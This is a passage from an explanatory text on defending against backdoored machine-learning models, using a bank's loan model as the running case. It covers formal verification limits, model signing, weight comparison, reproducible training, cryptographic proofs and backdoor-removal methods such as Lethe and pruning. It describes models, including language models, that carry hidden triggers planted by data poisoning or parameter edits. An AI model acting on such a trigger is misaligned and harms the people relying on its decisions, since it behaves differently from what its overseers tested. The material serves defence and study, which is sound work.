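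Verification programs exploit the fact that a network with cuts at zero, known as a ReLU network, is linear as long as no hidden unit switches on or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, standard methods can check a property quickly. The digit classifier's 128 hidden units could have up to 2¹²⁸ patterns, so the program tries to avoid going through them one by one. It calculates upper and lower limits for each unit, and splits the problem into cases only where the limits are too loose. Take this small network, with x between −1 and 1:

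output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so these limits alone allow an output as high as 2. If the program splits the problem at x = 0, one unit is off in each half, so the program finds the true maximum of 1.

The number of cases can still grow exponentially. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, but a fast method for always finding one would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

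One of these problems, 3-SAT, shows why. It gives a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c" and asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this unit outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds:

max(0, c − a − b)

The network has one such unit for each condition. If every variable were 0.5, all these units would output zero, so the network needs a penalty for values between 0 and 1. For each variable, it adds:

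a − max(0, 2a − 1)

This is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The sum of all these terms can be zero only if the puzzle has a solution. So a program that could always decide quickly whether the sum stays above zero could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a set of test networks built from 3-SAT puzzles. The largest has about 35,000 parameters, a third as many as the digit classifier. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and programs can verify many practical networks much faster.

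### What a certificate guarantees

A successful proof, or certificate, covers every input in the stated range, including those that no tester would think of, but guarantees nothing outside it. Many such proofs show that no small change to a particular image alters the model's answer. Even if the bank proved this for 10,000 images, a trigger that made a larger change could still work on all of them.

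The proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One benchmark consists entirely of false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, so a program that reports a proof of any of them probably has a bug.

The white-box theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues also limit what can be certified about adversarial examples. Suppose an honest training method produced models of the kind the theorems cover, all free of adversarial examples, and an efficient program could certify this for each one. The program could not certify a backdoored copy, because a small change to almost any input would trigger the backdoor. It could therefore tell honest models from backdoored ones, which the theorems rule out for any efficient program.

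### The size of networks that programs can handle

Seven verification programs competed in 2025, on networks of very different sizes. These are some of the networks in the competition:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image generators with a checking network | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
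| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The table shows what the programs attempted. A network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any program verified all its properties. Some VGGNet16 properties allowed only a single pixel to change. Fewer than half the teams voted to include VGGNet16 or the vision transformers in the main competition.

The vision transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The property to be proved covered changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel value. GPT-3 has about 2.3 million times as many parameters as the larger of these transformers and nearly 1,300 times as many as VGGNet16.

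In the language benchmark, a separate model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The programs then verify only a small network that sorts these lists into two classes, not a language model. A certificate for the small network covers a box of numbers that contains some known paraphrases of a sentence, but a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

Even a much faster program would need a precisely stated property to prove. "The approval score never rises with the amount requested" is easy to write as a mathematical condition, but nobody knows how to write "the model never writes insecure code" as one. One competitor, NNV, has a method that scales better to large networks, but its guarantees are only probabilistic, so the method could miss a rare trigger.

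Verification is more realistic for the bank if its loan model has five numerical inputs and a few thousand parameters. The collision-avoidance networks are about that size, and the competition allowed just under two minutes to check each of their properties.

### Why fewer parameters would not remove the obstacle

The cryptographic obstacle doesn't require a large model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved their white-box results for networks with one hidden layer. The difficulty of detection depends on n, which works like the length of a secret key. A 256-bit secret would fit in sixteen 16-bit parameters but has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Under the white-box definition, a larger model gives the detector more time, because the permitted running time grows with the model's size.

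The number of parameters still matters in other ways. A model needs enough of them to carry out the hidden calculation. Flexible models are harder to defend by training a replacement, and larger networks usually take longer to verify. Making a model smaller would help with these problems, but a backdoor with a long enough key could remain just as hard to find.

The size of the input, by contrast, limits how long the key can be. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the input has more than n bits. The 1.6 trillion combinations of age, income and loan amount in the bank's case amount to only 41 bits. If the bank ran a million combinations per second, it could record every decision in under three weeks, although it would still have to recognise the wrong ones. Names and addresses add hundreds of bits, which would make this search impractical even for a model with very few parameters.

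## Checking a model's origin and repairing it without finding the fault

If a bank can't tell from examining Snoogle's model whether anyone has tampered with it, the bank can still check where the file came from and how Snoogle trained the model. It can also assume that the model has a backdoor and try to remove it or limit the damage.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method always produces 256 bits, however large the file is. Changing a single weight from 0.0371 to 0.0412 gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The bank can therefore confirm that every parameter is unchanged without understanding any of them. Even a model with a trillion parameters, which takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, would take only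 about 33 minutes to check on a computer that hashes a gigabyte per second.

The bank needs the correct hash for comparison, but an attacker who controls the download page can replace the hash along with the file. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher calculates the signature from the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

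The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing program lists the hash of every file in the model, including its configuration and the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, and then signs the whole list. The user's program recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature. Publishers can sign with a company certificate, with their own key, or through a service called Sigstore, so that they don't have to look after a long-term key.

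A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since the key holder signed them. Checking it would catch a Lazarus edit made afterwards on a download site or the bank's own computers. It would not catch a backdoor that was already there at signing, so if Snoogle signs its own backdoored model, the model will pass the check.

In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group's AI work, mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by altering saved copies of the unfinished models. A signature added at the end of such a run would certify the sabotaged model. He also points out that several accounts offer Llama models on Hugging Face. One belongs to Meta, and others belong to security researchers who want to show that a familiar name is not enough. Any of the account holders could sign their files, so the bank has to check who signed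 a model as well as whether the signature is valid.

### Adoption and official guidance

OpenSSF released the first full version of its signing software in April 2025 and the formal standard in June. The chip company NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. These include a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that the copy is the one NVIDIA published, but not how Meta trained it.

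By July 2026, Maruseac's group was also working with Kaggle, another site where people share models, to sign models when users upload them. Maruseac said that software such as PyTorch might one day refuse to load a model with an invalid signature. Until software does this automatically, signatures mostly protect users who check them.

The group also wants to let publishers sign statements about a model's history, for example that one model is a quantized version of another. The format is not settled. If each statement has its own line in a file, an attacker could delete an inconvenient one.

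Official advice includes these checks among several precautions. Smith and Ingram, of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, advise organisations to check hashes or signatures, use reputable platforms, and test models in isolation before connecting them to other systems. Reese and colleagues recommend checking a model's origin, choosing data carefully, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring it continuously. They also want a dedicated team or a certification body to test models before critical use. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out maturity levels for organisations that adopt signing.

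### Comparing a model with its original

If Snoogle fine-tuned a public model, the bank can get a signed copy of the original and subtract its weights from Snoogle's. Microsoft recommends making this comparison before deployment and after every update, according to Help Net Security. One simple measure for each hidden unit is:

relative change = length of (new weights − old weights) / length of old weights

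This measure should expose an edit like Lazarus. Suppose honest fine-tuning has changed 12,000 units by about 1% each, and someone has then completely rewritten seven of them. Those seven will have changed by around 100% or more, so they will be easy to find. An inspector without the original can only judge whether the finished weights look unusual, which is much less reliable.

The comparison is less useful against a backdoor that Snoogle planted by fine-tuning, because fine-tuning also makes small changes to many weights. It will miss a backdoor that was already in the public model if Snoogle left it alone, because the weights responsible will be the same in both models. If Snoogle trained the model from scratch, there is no original to compare it with.

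### Repeating the training

The bank could instead hire an auditor to repeat Snoogle's training and see whether the result is the same. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, describe a way to do this that also settles disputes:

1. Snoogle hashes the model at regular intervals during training. It hashes these hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains.
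2. The auditor trains a model with the same program, data and random numbers, and calculates a final hash in the same way.
3. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare hashes further down until they find the first interval where their models diverged. For a run of 9,375 rounds, like the digit classifier's, about 14 comparisons are enough to find the exact round.
4. A judge repeats only that part of the training to decide which side is wrong.

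Unfortunately, honest runs often don't match, because computers round the results of their calculations and the order of the additions then affects the total. With three significant digits, for example:

(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

Different types of graphics processor add numbers in different orders, which causes tiny differences in rounding. Over thousands of rounds of training, these differences grow until the same program, data and random numbers produce noticeably different models. Earlier schemes for checking a model's origin accepted models that were similar rather than identical, and other researchers found ways to cheat those schemes.

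Srivastava and colleagues have Snoogle and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the differences between their results. Occasionally the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so Snoogle records which way it rounded in doubtful cases and the auditor rounds the same way. In tests of this method, three types of processor produced identical models, both in a full training run of an image classifier with 23 million parameters and in the fine-tuning of a language model with 117 million.

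The auditor needed at most about 25 corrections per round, but the trainer has to record far more decisions because it doesn't know which ones will matter. The image classifier's records took up about 91 megabytes per round after compression. At that rate, the classifier's full run of 100 passes through 50,000 images, in batches of 64, would need about 7 terabytes. In this early version of the software, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Srivastava and colleagues have not yet adapted the method to training spread across many processors, which is how developers train large models. The auditor also needs enough computing power to repeat the whole run.

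### Why the random seed matters

Snoogle can plant some of the undetectable backdoors described earlier by changing only the random numbers used in training. An auditor who reuses Snoogle's numbers will reproduce the backdoor exactly and approve the model.

As a precaution, Snoogle can generate all the random numbers from a single short number, called the seed, using a program both sides have agreed on. It then can't choose the numbers individually. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, have the trainer commit to a seed in a way others can verify. A dishonest trainer might still try thousands of seeds privately and commit to the one that suits it best. The bank can prevent this by helping to choose the seed. Snoogle first sends the hash of a secret number, the bank replies with its own number, and the program calculates the seed from both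 numbers.

Even if an auditor repeats the training perfectly, that doesn't show that the training data were harmless. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) makes this point about its own method, which guarantees only that the trainer used the data it provided. If those data contain 250 poisoned documents, the auditor will train the same backdoor into the second model.

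### Cryptographic proofs of training

Snoogle may not want to reveal its data or parameters. It could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the bank that it followed the agreed procedure without revealing either, and the bank could check the proof without repeating the training.

Such proofs are very slow to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that takes 22 minutes to prove one round of training on 16 images, for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving a run of 9,375 rounds would take 143 days. Their own method took about 6 seconds per round for a similar task.

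Proofs are more practical for adapters because most of the model stays fixed. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one round of training for a small adapter took 16.8 seconds, so 10,000 rounds would take about 47 hours. A laptop could check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. The proof covers only the fine-tuning, so it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the fixed part of the model.

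Snoogle would also have to disclose its training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs don't hide the procedure, which is often a trade secret.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reduces the computation by proving instead that a particular set of parameters reaches a stated score on given inputs. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the computation needed for this kind of proof doesn't depend on the number of training rounds. But a backdoored model also scores well on ordinary inputs, so the bank would learn little more than it does from its own accuracy test.

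### Repairing a model that may have a backdoor

If the bank can't rule out a backdoor, it can try to remove one without knowing the trigger. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, compared several methods:

- **Fine-tuning** trains the suspect model further on clean examples.
- **Fine-pruning** deletes neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs, then fine-tunes what is left.
- **Distillation** makes a cleaned copy of the model and trains the suspect model to imitate how the copy's attention works.
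- **Knowledge dilution**, their own method, mixes the suspect model's parameters with those of a clean one. It also adds dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

In its simplest form, the mixing step is a weighted average:

merged weights = t × clean weights + (1 − t) × suspect weights

Suppose both models add 6 to the score of the correct answer, but in the suspect model the trigger also adds 10 to a wrong answer. If a model's scores were simple weighted sums, an equal mixture of the two would still add 6 to the correct answer but only 5 to the wrong one, so the correct answer would win. Real networks are more complicated, and Lethe averages along a curve instead of a straight line, but it also aims to weaken the trigger's effect while preserving correct answers.

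The results below are for two kinds of backdoor in Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter model that had to recognise emotions in Twitter messages. One came from poisoned training data and needed several trigger words at once. An attacker planted the other by editing the parameters directly.

| Repair | Poisoned data: attack success | Poisoned data: accuracy | Edited parameters: attack success | Edited parameters: accuracy |
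|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.3% | 100% | 73.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 93.1% | 8.7% | 94.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 14.0% | 78.9% | 38.1% | 75.2% |
| Distillation | 17.1% | 89.8% | 37.9% | 85.6% |
| Lethe | 3.1% | 93.0% | 5.2% | 84.3% |

Fine-tuning had no effect on the first backdoor but removed most of the second. This may be because the edited model was still poor at its task, so training changed it more. Lethe's consistency is valuable because the bank doesn't know which kind of attack it faces. But Lethe needs clean examples and a trustworthy original to train the clean model from. If Snoogle trained a large model from scratch, the bank would have no original and no easy way to make one.

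Even at a success rate of 3.1%, a customer who applied 20 times would have a 47% chance of at least one approval, if the attempts were independent.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, from July 2026, describes a more selective way to delete neurons. A program searches for words that act like a trigger, finds the neurons most involved in the response, and removes about 0.1% of all neurons. Across six language models, this cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms, so a rate of 70% would fall below 3.5%. The models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance. The search depends on the model responding to near misses of the real trigger, and an attacker may be able to train the model to ignore them.

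TrojAI tested repairs too. Its teams' methods included "selective amnesia", which trains a model on randomly labelled data until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then teaches it the task again with correct labels. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying two fractions:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of accuracy kept)

In the June 2024 test on image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52. After pruning, triggers still worked 24% of the time, and models that had never had a backdoor were only 51% accurate. A bank that routinely pruned its models to repair them could therefore do more harm than attackers would.

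The best result that Reese and colleagues list for that test was 0.97, for a separate network that corrects the suspect model's activations. Triggers still worked 7% of the time, and clean models were 98% accurate. But the correcting network was trained on 288 other classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and on poisoned examples from them.

Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. Without the trigger, the bank also couldn't measure a repaired model's attack success rate.

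### Removing a backdoor with a guarantee

For some tasks, a proof can replace that measurement. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, even if it is undetectable. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose the correct loan score is a linear function of the applicant's details, and the bank wants to score an application x that may contain a trigger. The program never asks Snoogle's model about x. It picks two random applications on a straight line that starts at x, at distances d₁ and d₂, and gets the model's scores for them, s₁ and s₂. It then extends the line back to x:

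score for x = (d₂ × s₁ − d₁ × s₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

If the distances are 1 and 2 and the scores are 5 and 8, the score for x is (2 × 5 − 1 × 8) / 1 = 2. The trigger might have made the model give x a score of 100, but the calculation doesn't use that score. The program repeats the process with other pairs and takes the median, so a few bad answers don't matter.

The attacker can choose x but not the applications the program asks about. Each of those applications, taken separately, is equally likely to be any possible application. If Snoogle had tampered with enough answers to affect the median, the model would fail an ordinary accuracy test. Asking about applications very similar to x would be less safe, because Snoogle could have tampered with all of them without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy.

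The method guarantees that the bank's answer will almost certainly be within a margin δ of the answer from a clean model that doesn't depend on Snoogle's. The answer may still be wrong, as any clean model's may be, and Snoogle may be able to influence it within the margin. The method also magnifies ordinary errors, so with n inputs, Snoogle's model has to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all applications. For 50 inputs and a margin of 10 points, that means within 0.01 points. A second version tolerates larger errors and prevents systematic bias if the errors in the true scores are harmless random noise.

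The proofs cover two other classes of function:

- **Polynomials.** The method is similar, but errors grow much faster. Ignoring constants, they grow by a factor of up to (n × d²)ᵈ for a polynomial of degree d. With 50 inputs and degree 3, that is about 91 million.
- **Fourier-heavy functions.** These have yes/no inputs and consist of a few large terms of the kind that SPEX looks for. They include shallow decision trees. The program uses the suspect model only to find out which terms are large, then estimates their sizes from the bank's own labelled examples. The result is a complete clean model.

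The bank must assume that the correct answers are close to a function of one of these types, though it doesn't have to assume that Snoogle is honest. The proofs also require the inputs to follow a known distribution, such as one where all applications are equally likely, and real applications don't follow such a distribution. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work for every distribution.

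These conditions rule out most current uses of large models, since nobody can describe the correct next word in a text with a simple formula. In the linear case, the bank could often train its own model instead. With 50 inputs, a few hundred past loans might be enough. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work on real models.

### Limiting what the model can do

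A bank that doesn't know whether its model has been tampered with can still limit the harm. The damage from an attack like Lazarus depends on the agent's permissions, so Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, and restricting their connections to outside networks. It also recommends having a person approve risky actions, such as running commands or changing permissions.

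Snoogle's loan model only needs to read an application and return a decision, so the bank can run it without a network connection. The bank can also let the model approve loans of up to 5,000 on its own and send larger applications to staff. A customer who knew the trigger could still get small loans dishonestly, but 200 such loans would cost the bank at most a million. Staff should judge the larger applications before they see the model's decision, because a triggered approval looks like an ordinary one.
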